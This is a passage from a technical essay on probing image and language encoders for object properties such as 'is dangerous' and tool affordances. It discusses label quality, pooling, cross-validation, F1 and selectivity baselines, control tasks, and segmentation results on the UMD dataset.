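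The problem is worse for harmful properties, because people make general statements about harmful things on thin evidence. *From concepts to models* reproduces estimates from an earlier experiment where 17 people judged how often various general statements hold. The average estimate was 33% for statements about striking harms, such as "pit bulls maul children", and 70% for statements like "cars have radios". A strict reading of "common trait" would exclude most dangers of this sort, including the ones a safety researcher would most want in the table.

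Some of GPT-4o's irregular replies were "sometimes", and Oneata and colleagues don't explain whether their program counted these as a yes or a no. This hardly matters for colour, but for danger "sometimes" is often the best answer, and a list of the concepts that received it would be a ready-made set of borderline cases.

Sommerauer and Fokkens let their workers answer "yes", "mostly", "possibly" or "no". They counted the first two as positive and "no" as negative, and left out "possibly" and anything disputed. Together with the examples they had taken from the CSLB norms, this gave 177 dangerous and 104 harmless concepts. Most of the labels are sensible. For example, rhinoceroses and cocaine are labelled dangerous, while giraffes and imitation pistols are labelled harmless. But a screwdriver is also labelled harmless and an allergy dangerous, and many people would disagree with both.

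Leaving out the disputed cases also makes the test easier. When Sommerauer and Fokkens treated every unlisted property as a "no", a linear probe on word embeddings scored an F1 of 0.57 for danger. On the cleaned set, it scored 0.88. Some of that gain is surely real, because the probe no longer lost points for correct answers. But 63% of the cleaned set is dangerous, so a probe that always answered "dangerous" would score an F1 of 0.77.

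A yes-or-no label is fine for firearms and pillows. For corkscrews, ladders and kitchen knives, it would be better to record the share of raters who say "yes" and fit a regression to that. If researchers need yes-or-no labels anyway, they can leave the disputed objects out of the training set and use them as a separate test. A probe that has learned something like danger should give a corkscrew a probability between a pillow's and a grenade's.

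Grading does not help when a label is right for the class but wrong for the picture. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examined this mismatch in CUB, a set of bird photographs labeled both by species and by image. Some features typical of a species can't be seen in a given photograph because of the bird's pose or because something blocks the view. Other features are visible in the photograph but missing from the species labels, which were set by majority vote. A model that reported exactly what each image shows would therefore lose points when scored against the species labels. Averaging the pictures of a concept, as Oneata and colleagues do, reduces the problem when some of the knives are photographed in a knife block, but it doesn't help if most of the photographs hide the blade.

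### Do GPT-4o's labels favour encoders trained with text?

GPT-4o learned much of what it knows about objects from text, as did CLIP and SigLIP through captions. Random mistakes in GPT-4o's labels would lower every encoder's score. But suppose GPT-4o labelled all spiders dangerous because people write about them that way. An encoder trained on captions might have learned the same association, and it would then match the wrong labels better than DINOv2, which was trained without text. The caption-trained encoder's higher score would look like better knowledge of danger. This is a serious objection because the main purpose of the McRae×THINGS study is to compare encoders trained with and without text.

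Some evidence in the study counts against the labels being biased towards text. Text-only language models should gain the most from such a bias, but the ones Oneata and colleagues probed did relatively better on the Binder ratings, which came from people. Among 17 models, the language model DeBERTa v3 ranked seventh on GPT-4o's labels and second on the human ratings, while Gemma went from third to first. This isn't conclusive, because the Binder ratings cover far fewer concepts and are based on different questions, and those differences could explain the change in ranking.

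For image encoders, the comparison shows no consistent bias. CLIP's image encoder beat Swin-V2 by 1.4 points on GPT-4o's labels and tied with it on the Binder ratings. But when Oneata and colleagues converted the ratings to yes-or-no labels by splitting them at the median, CLIP led by 1.6 points.

A second possible leak affects only the language models. GPT-4o also wrote the example sentences used to produce Gemma's embeddings, so a sentence about a grenade could have mentioned that it is dangerous. Oneata and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o to write new sentences that avoided the properties it had assigned to the concept. Gemma's average score fell only from 44.4 to 43.8, so the leak was small.

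This evidence doesn't rule out a bias towards text in the "is dangerous" labels in particular. After subtracting the score expected from guessing, Gemma scored 51.0 on this property, CLIP's image encoder 44.8 and Swin-V2 38.7. A bias towards text in the labels could explain that order, but so could people learning and writing about danger mostly in words. CLIP's text encoder scored only 38.9, which fits neither explanation well.

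Human relabelling could decide between them. Relabelling one column with five judgements on each of 1,854 concepts would take 9,270 judgements. Suresh and colleagues paid $1.40 for about 110 judgements, and at that rate the column would cost about $118 before fees, slightly less than the GPT-4o labels cost for the entire table. A researcher could then refit the probes on the human labels. The objection would be wrong about danger if Gemma and CLIP kept their lead over Swin-V2, and right if the lead shrank and most of the loss came from concepts where GPT-4o and the raters disagreed.

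The raters would need to see the photographs for at least part of the work, because someone who reads the word "spider" and answers from memory may be relying on the same stories that GPT-4o learned from.

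## Extracting features and fitting and scoring the probe

After labeling every concept yes or no for "is dangerous", a researcher still needs one vector for each concept. An image encoder produces hundreds of vectors per photograph, and THINGS has about 14 photographs per concept, so the researcher has to choose which vectors to keep and how to combine them.

### From photographs to one vector per concept

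Most of the encoders in this literature are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and updates all the vectors together in a series of layers. The CLIP encoder that Oneata and colleagues probed has 256 patches, in a 16 by 16 grid. They took the patch vectors from the last layer, averaged them into one vector per photograph, and then averaged the photographs. If a concept has $n$ photographs with $m$ patches each, and $h_{ij}$ is the vector for patch $j$ of photograph $i$, the concept's vector is

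$$x = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h_{ij}\right)$$

Averaging the patches gives every part of the picture equal weight. A knife that covers 5% of a photograph fills about 13 of the 256 patches, and the rest show the table and other objects on it. Averaging loses less information about the knife than these numbers suggest, because patches exchange information at every layer, so background patches can also contain some information about the knife.

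Many vision transformers also have a summary vector, the CLS token, which gathers information from the whole image. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, compared it with the patch average on computer-drawn scenes of people and animals. They fitted linear probes to DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, to predict each figure's position, and scored them by $R^2$, the share of the variation in position that the probe accounts for. Using the patch average instead of the CLS token raised $R^2$ from 0.87 to 0.91 for the small animals and lowered it from 0.89 to 0.77 for the larger people. A probe for danger might react differently, but the choice of pooling can change a score by several points on the same encoder.

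During training, CLIP compares captions with a vector computed from the CLS token, so the last layer's patch vectors never enter that comparison. SigLIP combines all its patch vectors before comparing them with text. Averaging the patch vectors may therefore put CLIP at a slight disadvantage.

The last layer, where features are usually extracted, often isn't the best place to extract them. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, fitted nearly 90,000 probes to 15 vision models on 18 image classification datasets. They compared the last layer's output with the output of every earlier layer and of intermediate steps inside each layer. For the 307-million-parameter DINOv2, the best location beat the last layer's output by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The gain was 8.4 points on Quickdraw, a set of rough sketches,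 and 0.1 points on photographs of flowers.

Odonnat and colleagues call these "oracle" gains because finding the best location required the test scores. Always probing the same intermediate step inside the last layer, without searching, recovered about 42% of the gain on average. The gains were larger on datasets where the models transferred less well. THINGS consists of ordinary photographs from the web, so probing the last layer probably lowers performance only slightly there. This is a guess because the study tested class labels rather than properties and did not include CLIP or SigLIP.

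Averaging 14 photographs shrinks the random variation between them by a factor of about 3.7, the square root of 14. A probe that scores well on averages could do much worse on individual photographs, so anyone who wants to use it on a camera feed would need to test it on individual photographs.

### Fitting the probe

The usual probe for yes-or-no properties, a weighted sum passed through the logistic function, is called a logistic regression. With weights $w$ and a constant $b$, it gives concept $c$ the probability

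$$p_c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot x_c + b)}}$$

The fitting procedure looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_c \left[\,y_c \log p_c + (1-y_c)\log(1-p_c)\,\right] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_c$ is 1 if the label is yes and 0 if it is no. The sum is large when the probe gives a low probability to the correct answer. The last term is the regularisation, a penalty on large weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Oneata and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each of the 278 properties.

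The penalty makes the scale of the embeddings matter. If one encoder outputs numbers a tenth the size of another's, its probe needs weights ten times as large to reach the same sums, which makes the penalty a hundred times as large. Odonnat and colleagues avoid most of this problem by first rescaling every dimension to the same spread.

For graded labels such as the Binder ratings, linear regression replaces logistic regression. It predicts the rating as $w \cdot x_c + b$ and minimises the squared error. Oneata and colleagues report the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is in the same units as the 0-to-6 scale.

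### Holding out whole concepts

Suppose a researcher skips the averaging, gives each of the 26,107 photographs the label of its concept, and sets aside a random fifth for testing. Of 14 photographs of kitchen knives, about 11 end up in the training set and 3 in the test set. The probe can then classify the test knives correctly because they look like the training knives, without relying on anything that knives share with grenades. The chance that all 14 photographs of a concept land in the test set is $(1/5)^{14}$, less than one in a billion, so for practically every test photograph, the training set contains others of the same concept with the same label.

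If photographs of the same kind of object appear on both sides of the split, the score measures how well the encoder groups pictures of the same kind of object. To test whether the probe can recognise danger in a kind of object it wasn't fitted on, the researcher has to keep all photographs of each kind on the same side.

Oneata and colleagues averaged first, then used five-fold stratified cross-validation. For danger, they divided the 1,854 concepts into five groups of about 371, each with about 60 dangerous concepts. They fitted the probe on four groups and scored it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been the test set once. Then they repeated the whole procedure with a new division and averaged all ten scores.

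A researcher who keeps the photographs separate can assign whole concepts to the five groups. Keeping them separate gives about 20,900 training vectors instead of 1,483, but no additional labels, because eleven more pictures of a knife don't provide new information about which kinds of object count as dangerous.

Even when the test concepts are held out of training, the training set can include a rifle and the test set a shotgun. A probe could then classify the shotgun correctly just by recognising it as a gun, so a stricter test would hold out all weapons at once.

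### Precision, recall, F1 and selectivity

A true positive (TP) is a concept that the probe correctly marks as dangerous, a false positive (FP) is a harmless concept marked dangerous, and a false negative (FN) is a dangerous concept marked harmless. Precision and recall, applied to the probe's answers instead of GPT-4o's, are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

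$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

F1 ignores the harmless concepts that the probe gets right. This is useful for scoring the danger probe because 1,555 of the 1,854 concepts are harmless, so a probe that never answered "yes" would have an accuracy of 84% but an F1 of 0.

F1 needs a baseline too, because a guesser can score above zero. If a share $p$ of the concepts are dangerous and a guesser says "yes" at random to a share $q$ of them, its precision is $p$ and its recall is $q$, so

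$$F_1 = \frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

For danger, $p = 299/1{,}854 = 0.161$. A guesser that predicts "yes" at the same rate has $q = p$, so the formula reduces to $F_1 = p$, or about 16 out of 100. Oneata and colleagues subtract the expected score of "a probe that learned a frequency bias" from the probe's score and call the difference selectivity.

CLIP's image encoder has a selectivity of 44.8 for "is dangerous". The study gives only the selectivity for this property, so the raw F1 must be inferred from an assumed baseline. It would be 60.9 if the baseline is 16.1, or 72.6 if the baseline came from a guesser that always says "yes".

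This can be checked against the study's averages. On McRae×THINGS, the average raw F1 is 11.4 points higher than the average selectivity for every model, as one would expect if the baseline depends only on the labels. On the Binder ratings, which are split at the median so that about half the concepts count as "yes", the gap is between 50 and 51 points. Guessing at the property's frequency would give 50 and always saying "yes" would give 67, which rules out the second reading. Tossing a coin for each concept would also give 50, but that isn't a frequency bias, so 60.9 is very likely right. Anyone with the published labels could confirm it by checking that the 278 properties are true of 11.4% of the concepts on average. The project page by Oneata and colleagues has an interactive demo with predictions for each concept.

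| Answers on "is dangerous" | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Never "yes" | 83.9 | 0 |
| "Yes" at random to 16.1% | 72.9 | 16.1 |
| Coin toss | 50.0 | 24.4 |
| Always "yes" | 16.1 | 27.8 |
| CLIP's image encoder (inferred) | about 87 | 60.9 |

The accuracy in the last row assumes that precision and recall are equal. The probe would then find 182 of the 299 dangerous concepts, miss 117, and raise about 117 false alarms. Its accuracy would be less than four points higher than that of a probe that never predicts "yes".

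The highest possible selectivity depends on how many concepts have the property, which can distort comparisons between properties. A perfect probe has a selectivity of 84 for danger, but 98 for a property that is true of only 2% of concepts. On danger, CLIP's image encoder scores below its average across properties by selectivity (44.8 against 48.4), but slightly above it by raw F1 (60.9 against 59.8). Comparisons between encoders on the same property are unaffected, because selectivity subtracts the same number from each encoder's F1.

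The scores are also noisy. With 299 dangerous concepts and a recall of about 61%, the recall alone has a sampling error of nearly 3 points. The noise is worse for rare properties. If a property has 20 positive concepts, each test group contains four. A probe that finds two of them without false alarms has an F1 of 67, and finding one more raises it to 86.

### More dimensions than examples can pin down

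DINOv2-large turns a picture into 1,024 numbers, so its danger probe has 1,025 adjustable values, including the constant. Its training set has 1,483 concepts, about 239 of them dangerous. With so many adjustable values, a probe can fit the training labels perfectly even if those labels were random.

Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how likely this is. Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions, with no special alignments among them, and toss a coin for each label. The probability that a linear probe can separate every "yes" from every "no" is

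$$\frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

This is the probability of getting at most $d$ heads in $N-1$ coin tosses, or here, at most 1,024 heads in 1,482 tosses. The expected number is 741 with a standard deviation of about 19, so the probability is practically 1. Labels with few positives, like those for danger, are even easier to separate than labels assigned by coin toss.

A perfect training score is therefore no evidence that an embedding contains anything about danger, and only scores on held-out concepts can be used to judge this. Training scores also can't be compared between encoders of different widths. The GloVe word vectors in the same study have 300 numbers, and 1,482 coin tosses almost never give 300 heads or fewer, so a probe on GloVe would fail to fit random labels that a probe on DINOv2 fits perfectly.

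Perfect separation causes a second problem if $\lambda$ is zero. Once the probe gets every training label right, doubling all the weights moves the probabilities closer to 0 and 1 and lowers the loss each time. No best set of weights exists, so their size depends on when the software stops. The yes-or-no answers can still be good, because they depend only on whether each sum is above or below zero. But the probabilities become extreme, so they would be a poor measure of how dangerous an object is when it falls between clear cases, as a corkscrew does between a pillow and a grenade.

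It is unclear whether this happened in the McRae×THINGS study. Oneata and colleagues write that they used the "default implementation without regularization" from scikit-learn, a Python library, with a limit of 1,000 iterations. But according to its documentation, scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* applies regularisation by default, with $C = 1$, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. The current version has the same default. Either the researchers kept the default and their probes had a penalty, or they turned regularisation off and didn't use the default. The held-out scores are legitimate in both cases, but anyone reproducing them would have to try both settings.

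The Binder regressions have far less data. Each split uses 124 of the 155 concepts for training and 31 for testing. Oneata and colleagues used no regularisation, which is the default for linear regression. With 1,024 weights and 124 ratings, infinitely many probes have zero training error, whatever the ratings are. The software picks the one with the smallest weights. That probe can still predict new concepts reasonably well, but it has also fitted all the noise in the training ratings.

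The effect of noise in the ratings depends on the number of dimensions, $d$. In an idealised case where the features are independent and have equal variance, the noise adds about $N/(d-N)$ times its own variance to the squared error on new concepts, where $N$ is the number of training concepts. With 124 training concepts, this factor is 0.14 for 1,024 dimensions and 0.70 for 300. Unregularised regression should therefore predict less accurately from short vectors than from long ones, even if both contain the same information.

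The published scores fit this pattern. On the median-split ratings, the 300-dimensional Numberbatch word vectors tie with Swin-V2 at an F1 of 74.5, but in the regression their error is 0.83, compared with 0.74 for Swin-V2. GloVe also beats CLIP's text encoder on the split ratings but loses to it in the regression. Splitting at the median discards detail, which could explain some of the difference. Refitting with ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the weights, would show how much of the gap comes from the fitting method.

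An RMSE of 0.74 is also hard to interpret by itself. It helps to compare it with the error from always predicting a property's average rating, which equals the standard deviation of the ratings. An unregularised probe can have a larger error than this baseline.

### Control tasks and untrained encoders

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. Its probes predicted the part of speech of each word in a sentence, out of 45 categories, from the vectors of an early language model called ELMo. For the control task, each word in the vocabulary was assigned one random category, so "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. ELMo can't have learned these categories from language, so a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's category. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as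 accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the large neural network can memorise almost anything, so its high score on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Weight decay (the penalty $\lambda$) and smaller training sets could also make the neural network more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training, did not reliably help. A danger probe has only one row of weights, so its rank is already 1, and the practical ways to restrict it are to add a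 penalty or use fewer input dimensions.

To adapt the control task to pictures, the researcher treats each concept as a word and each photograph as one occurrence of that word. The researcher labels a random 16% of concepts "dangerous", gives every photograph of a concept the same label, and refits the probe. If the split is by image, the training set includes photographs of every concept, so the probe can score well on these meaningless labels. Hewitt and Liang note that the highest expected score on a control task is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus chance on the rest. If whole concepts are held out, no test concept occurs in training, so the highest expected score is chance.

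Subtracting a control score and subtracting a guessing score then give nearly the same result, which is why Oneata and colleagues can cite the control-task paper for their own version of selectivity. But the guessing score depends only on the labels, so it would stay at 16 if photographs of the same concept leaked from training into testing. The control score would rise, so only the control task would reveal the leak. The numbers from the two studies also aren't comparable, because the 26.0 for ELMo is a difference in accuracy from a probe that could memorise, while the 44.8 for danger is a difference in F1 from a guesser.

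Neither version shows how much of a score is due to the encoder's training, so researchers also probe an untrained encoder with the same architecture but random weights. An untrained SigLIP has an average selectivity of 15.4 on McRae×THINGS. Its average precision is 26.2, more than twice what guessing would give, so the selectivity doesn't come only from predicting "yes" more often than a frequency guesser would. The trained SigLIP has a selectivity of 50.1, so training accounts for about 35 points. Doing the same subtraction for danger requires the untrained encoder's score on danger, because the average could be misleading for a single property.

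Hewitt and Liang found that an untrained baseline can be hard to interpret without a control task. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer, and a probe on an untrained network reached 96.3%. Judged by accuracy alone, training seems to have added almost nothing. But selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

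The untrained encoder also needs a penalty suited to its features. In their test on drawn scenes, Kutluozen and colleagues first used one fixed penalty for all encoders, and the untrained DINOv3 averaged an $R^2$ of 0.33. Its features vary less than the trained ones, so the same penalty constrained its probe more. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, the score rose to 0.66. The trained model was still better, at 0.88 with the fixed penalty, but by much less than it first seemed. If the McRae×THINGS probes did use the default penalty, the 15.4 for the untrained SigLIP may be too low for the same reason.

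### Common faults and their symptoms

| Fault | Symptom |
|---|---|
| Photographs of one concept in both training and test sets | Random labels for concepts score well above guessing |
| Reporting training scores | Nearly every property looks perfect in a wide embedding |
| Reporting accuracy for a rare property | High accuracy with an F1 near zero |
| Choosing the layer or penalty by its test score | The score falls on new concepts, and the "best" layer changes between splits |
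| Using one penalty for embeddings of different scales | Some encoders improve sharply when the penalty is tuned |
| Too few positive concepts | The score jumps from one test group to the next |

A 24-layer encoder with eight possible locations per layer has 192 places to probe. Scores are noisy, so if the place is chosen by test score, the best of the 192 scores will be partly luck. It is better to choose the place using only the training concepts, by splitting them again, and then score that choice once on the test concepts.

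Test labels can also leak into the probe more subtly, before the data is split. If a researcher picks the 50 dimensions that correlate best with danger across all 1,854 concepts and then cross-validates a probe on them, the test labels have already influenced which dimensions the probe receives, even though the cross-validation looks proper.

Researchers can catch most leaks of this kind by shuffling the danger labels among the concepts and rerunning everything, including the choice of layer and dimensions. The held-out F1 should fall to around 16. It may be somewhat higher if the probe predicts "yes" too often, but the expected F1 of a probe with no information is at most 27.8, the score for always predicting "yes". If the average over several shuffles is clearly above 27.8, the test labels are leaking into the procedure.

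## What probes recover about use and danger

Oneata and colleagues fitted probes for the 278 properties in McRae×THINGS to 17 models, including language models trained without images. The table gives the average selectivity for seven of the models and their average error on the Binder ratings, where lower is better.

| Model | What it learned from | Mean F1 selectivity, McRae×THINGS | Error (RMSE), Binder |
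|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 4 billion images with text | 50.1 | 0.71 |
| Gemma | Text only | 49.8 | 0.67 |
| CLIP's image encoder | 400 million images with text | 48.4 | 0.74 |
| Swin-V2 | 14 million images, probably with class labels | 47.0 | 0.74 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million images alone | 44.5 | 0.80 |
| ViT-MAE | 1.3 million images alone | 35.6 | 0.94 |
| Untrained SigLIP | Nothing | 15.4 | 1.43 |

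The best of these probes, SigLIP's, still make many mistakes. Their average precision is 67.5% and their average recall is 58.4%, so about a third of their positive predictions are wrong and they miss about four in ten objects that have the property.

SigLIP, PaliGemma and Gemma scored within 0.3 points of each other at the top, so their order means little. PaliGemma, a VLM whose image encoder started out as SigLIP, scored 49.9. The gaps between the lower-scoring models are much larger, and every trained model scored far above the untrained SigLIP.

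The same properties also tend to score high or low across models. "Is mammal" had the highest score, and "different sizes" consistently had the lowest. Image encoders may score low on "different sizes" partly because averaging a concept's photographs removes the differences between them. But the language models failed on it too. Almost everything comes in different sizes, so the labels may be close to arbitrary.

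### Use and background knowledge

Oneata and colleagues found that image encoders, especially those trained with captions, generally beat the older word vectors on both functional and encyclopaedic properties, and to some extent also beat Gemma and DeBERTa. This is surprising because people often write about what corkscrews do, whereas a photograph of a corkscrew rarely shows a cork coming out.

The scores by property type appear only in a bar chart, so there are no exact figures. Taxonomic properties, such as "is mammal", and properties of motion and taste were among the easiest to recover. On the Binder ratings, the strong language models, the caption-trained encoders and Swin-V2 performed about equally well in every domain.

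Surprisingly, DINOv2, which was trained without any text, averages 44.5, higher than all three sets of word vectors. GloVe and FastText, which give each word one fixed vector learned from 840 billion words of web text, average 39.1 and 40.2. Numberbatch, which adds a database of statements about how words are related, averages 44.1. If DINOv2's score on functional properties is in line with its average, then pictures contain a good deal of information about what objects are for, or at least about which objects share a use. This comparison does not show how much of that information comes just from recognizing an object's category.

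However, the comparison with text depends on how researchers extract the vectors. Gemma scored only 18.8 when Oneata and colleagues gave it each word in isolation and used its input layer. Adding a space before the word, which changes how Gemma splits it, raised the score to 32.8. The score reached 49.8 when they used ten example sentences per word, took the last piece of the word instead of averaging over its pieces, and averaged over the later layers. DeBERTa rose from 31.4 to 45.5 when they averaged its earlier layers instead of using the last one.

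Gemma's score varies by 31 points depending on how the model is used, which is more than the 21.1 points between the worst and best of the trained image encoders (29.0 and 50.1). Oneata and colleagues searched for a good extraction method for the language models but not for the image encoders, so a better method might raise the image scores slightly.

Gemma also has only 2 billion parameters, and a larger language model might encode more about what objects are used for. The result therefore shows that image encoders can match small language models on these properties, but not that pictures are generally as good a source of this information as text.

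### The scores for "is dangerous"

Oneata and colleagues give exact scores for four properties and four models.

| Property | Swin-V2 | CLIP's image encoder | CLIP's text encoder | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has 4 legs | 78.5 | 76.6 | 71.6 | 75.7 |
| tastes sweet | 72.9 | 72.9 | 59.8 | 71.8 |
| made of wood | 46.1 | 47.8 | 43.8 | 49.7 |
| is dangerous | 38.7 | 44.8 | 38.9 | 51.0 |

Swin-V2 scores about twice as high on four legs as on danger. How common each property is could explain part of the gap, since a perfect probe would score only 84 on danger. But Swin-V2 still gets only 46% of the way from guessing to a perfect score on danger, compared with at least 78% on four legs.

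Danger and wood may both be hard to classify because many objects are borderline cases. All four models classified skis as not made of wood, while GPT-4o labeled them as made of wood, and skis can be made of wood or other materials. Corkscrews are a similar borderline case for danger. The invisibility of danger seems a weaker explanation for its low scores, because sweetness is also invisible and Swin-V2 scores 72.9 on it, while wood is usually visible and its scores are almost as low as those for danger.

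Danger is also the only one of the four properties where Gemma clearly beats both image encoders. It scores 12.3 points higher than Swin-V2 on danger and 3.6 higher on wood, but slightly lower on the other two. Adding back the 16.1 points expected from guessing gives raw F1 scores on danger of about 67 for Gemma and 55 for Swin-V2. If each probe's precision equals its recall, Gemma's probe finds about 201 of the 299 dangerous concepts and Swin-V2's finds about 164.

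Text may contain information about danger that images lack, or GPT-4o's labels may favour models trained on text. These scores are consistent with both explanations. The researchers also chose the four properties as illustrations, and four are too few to show that danger is unusual among the 278 properties.

The probes on both image encoders classified a tablecloth as having four legs, probably because photographs of tablecloths usually include a table. A probe for danger might similarly classify an oven glove as dangerous because the photographs show it next to a hot oven, or a holster because there is a gun in it. The probes on all four models also classified the kangaroo as having four legs, which is wrong according to GPT-4o's labels, although the answer depends on whether the front limbs count as legs.

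### Harm and Benefit in the Binder ratings

A second test uses the Binder ratings, which are graded human judgements, instead of GPT-4o's labels. Harm and Benefit were among the harder dimensions to predict, along with Pleasant, Unpleasant and Happy. Oneata and colleagues call this surprising. The dimensions for sound were the hardest, while those for time and negative emotions such as anger were fairly easy.

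However, the error used for this comparison depends on how much the ratings vary. Suppose nearly all of the 155 objects get a rating close to zero for anger, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A probe that ignores the picture and always predicts the average has an error of 0.3. Now suppose the ratings for harm have a standard deviation of 1.5, because some objects are harmless and others are very harmful, and a probe predicts them with an error of 0.9. That probe accounts for

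$$1 - \left(\frac{0.9}{1.5}\right)^2 = 0.64$$

of the variance in harm, while the anger probe accounts for none. By raw error, the useless anger probe still looks three times as good.

The standard deviations here are invented, but few photographable objects have much to do with anger, so something like this may well have happened. *Prediction is not Explanation* (2025) also warns that because every cell in the Binder ratings has a value, even nonsensical feature values can get unexpectedly good scores. Dividing each error by the standard deviation of that dimension's ratings would show whether harm is hard to predict or its ratings just vary a lot.

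Harm in the Binder ratings also differs from "is dangerous" in McRae×THINGS. Participants rated how strongly they associate an object with a quality, so a bandage could plausibly get a moderate rating for harm even though most people wouldn't call it dangerous. A low error on Harm would therefore be weak evidence that a probe can recognise hazards.

### What one danger property can show

The danger probes show that the averaged embeddings contain some information about danger that carries over to new kinds of objects. CLIP's image encoder has a selectivity of 44.8, far too high to be due to chance.

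F1 scores don't show which dangers a probe detects. If precision equals recall, the probe on CLIP's image encoder finds about 182 of the 299 dangerous concepts. Suppose 150 of the 299 are weapons and large animals, and the other 149 are things like ladders and electrical equipment. One probe could find 91 from each group, while another found all 150 weapons and animals but only 32 of the rest. With the same number of false alarms, both would have the same F1. But the second would be a poor choice for a household robot, which will encounter ladders far more often than large animals.

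"Is dangerous" also doesn't distinguish cutting from burning or poisoning, which call for different precautions. An encoder might represent sharp things well and poisonous things badly, and a single danger score wouldn't show this. To check, researchers would have to add columns such as "can burn someone" and "is toxic" to the table, or at least sort the missed objects by the kind of harm they cause.

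F1 also gives a missed danger and a false alarm the same weight, which a safety system usually shouldn't do. Lowering the probability threshold for labeling an object dangerous would catch more dangerous objects but also cause more false alarms. A robot builder would learn much more from a full precision-recall curve than from a single selectivity score.

### "Can cut here" and "is used for cutting"

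Many hazards and most uses involve only part of an object. A probe on an averaged embedding can't be relied on to find the part, even when its answer about the whole object is right. Let $h_1, \dots, h_m$ be the vectors for the $m$ patches of a picture. Because both the average and the probe are linear, the probe's sum for the picture is the average of its sums for the patches:

$$w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j\right) + b = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(w \cdot h_j + b\right)$$

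A researcher could therefore apply a probe for "used for cutting" to each patch and draw the results as a map. But the training only constrains the average across patches, so the high values could be on the blade, the handle or even the chopping board without changing the probe's prediction for the knife.

A probe needs training labels for specific places in the image to learn which part of an object cuts. Such labels also change what counts as an error. If a knife covers 100 patches, 40 on the blade and 60 on the handle, a probe that marks all 100 as "cut" has recognised a cutting tool but is wrong about the 60 handle patches.

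The two properties can also apply to different objects. A broken bottle can cut along its edge even though cutting is not its use, so "can cut here" is usually more useful for predicting injuries.

### Finding seven affordances on tools

*Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models* tests for properties tied to a location in the picture. It uses the UMD dataset, which labels every pixel. The labels cover seven affordances: grasp, cut, scoop, contain, pound, support and wrap-grasp. The dataset has about 11,800 pictures for training and 14,020 for testing.

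The researchers took features from four depths of each frozen encoder and joined them into one long vector for each position in the picture. For a 12-layer transformer, these were layers 3, 6, 9 and 12. The probe, or "head", first rescales each number in the vector to a common spread. Then it computes one weighted sum per class,

$$s_k(p) = w_k \cdot f(p) + b_k$$

where $f(p)$ is the rescaled vector at position $p$ and $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights and constant for class $k$. The weights are the same at every position, and the class with the largest sum wins. The head has no hidden layers and trains for at most two passes through the data, so it can't do much more than separate what the encoder has already made separable.

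The score is the intersection over union (IoU). For each affordance, it divides the number of pixels that the head marks correctly by the number that either the head or the label marks:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

IoU is stricter than F1, so an IoU of 0.61 corresponds to an F1 of about 0.76. The table gives IoU for three of the affordances and the average over all seven. The last two columns, from an earlier probing study, give each encoder's error when a probe predicts the distance to each point in a scene and the direction each surface faces.

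| Encoder | Trained on | Cut | Pound | Contain | Mean of seven | Distance error (m) | Direction error (°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 0.608 | 0.766 | 0.808 | 0.670 | 0.33 | 22.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Generating images from text | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.797 | 0.585 | 0.48 | 24.7 |
| SAM | Outlining objects | 0.632 | 0.475 | 0.790 | 0.546 | 0.57 | 26.9 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 0.529 | 0.542 | 0.756 | 0.520 | 0.94 | 34.7 |
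| SigLIP | Images with text | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.736 | 0.517 | 0.72 | 35.0 |
| DINO | Images alone | 0.505 | 0.300 | 0.801 | 0.477 | 0.51 | 28.4 |

In the UMD study, DINOv2 is clearly the best, although SAM beats it on cutting. SigLIP, which had the highest average on McRae×THINGS, is last on cutting. The UMD study used smaller versions of SigLIP and DINOv2 than Oneata and colleagues did, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, but they do show that an encoder family can be good at predicting properties of whole objects and mediocre at locating affordances.

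All six encoders do well on "contain", with scores from 0.736 to 0.808, perhaps because the inside of a bowl or cup is large and easy to see. Scores on "pound" vary more, from 0.300 to 0.766, so the seven affordances differ in how well they separate good encoders from bad ones.

The table has no untrained encoder, so it's unclear how much of each score depends on training. DINOv2 also has a small advantage in resolution because its patches are 14 pixels wide, while those of DINO, CLIP, SigLIP and SAM are 16. It divides a padded 640 by 480 picture into 1,610 patches instead of 1,200. The smaller patches should help with narrow parts such as blades, but they probably don't explain DINOv2's lead of 0.15 over CLIP.

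### Does geometry explain the scores?

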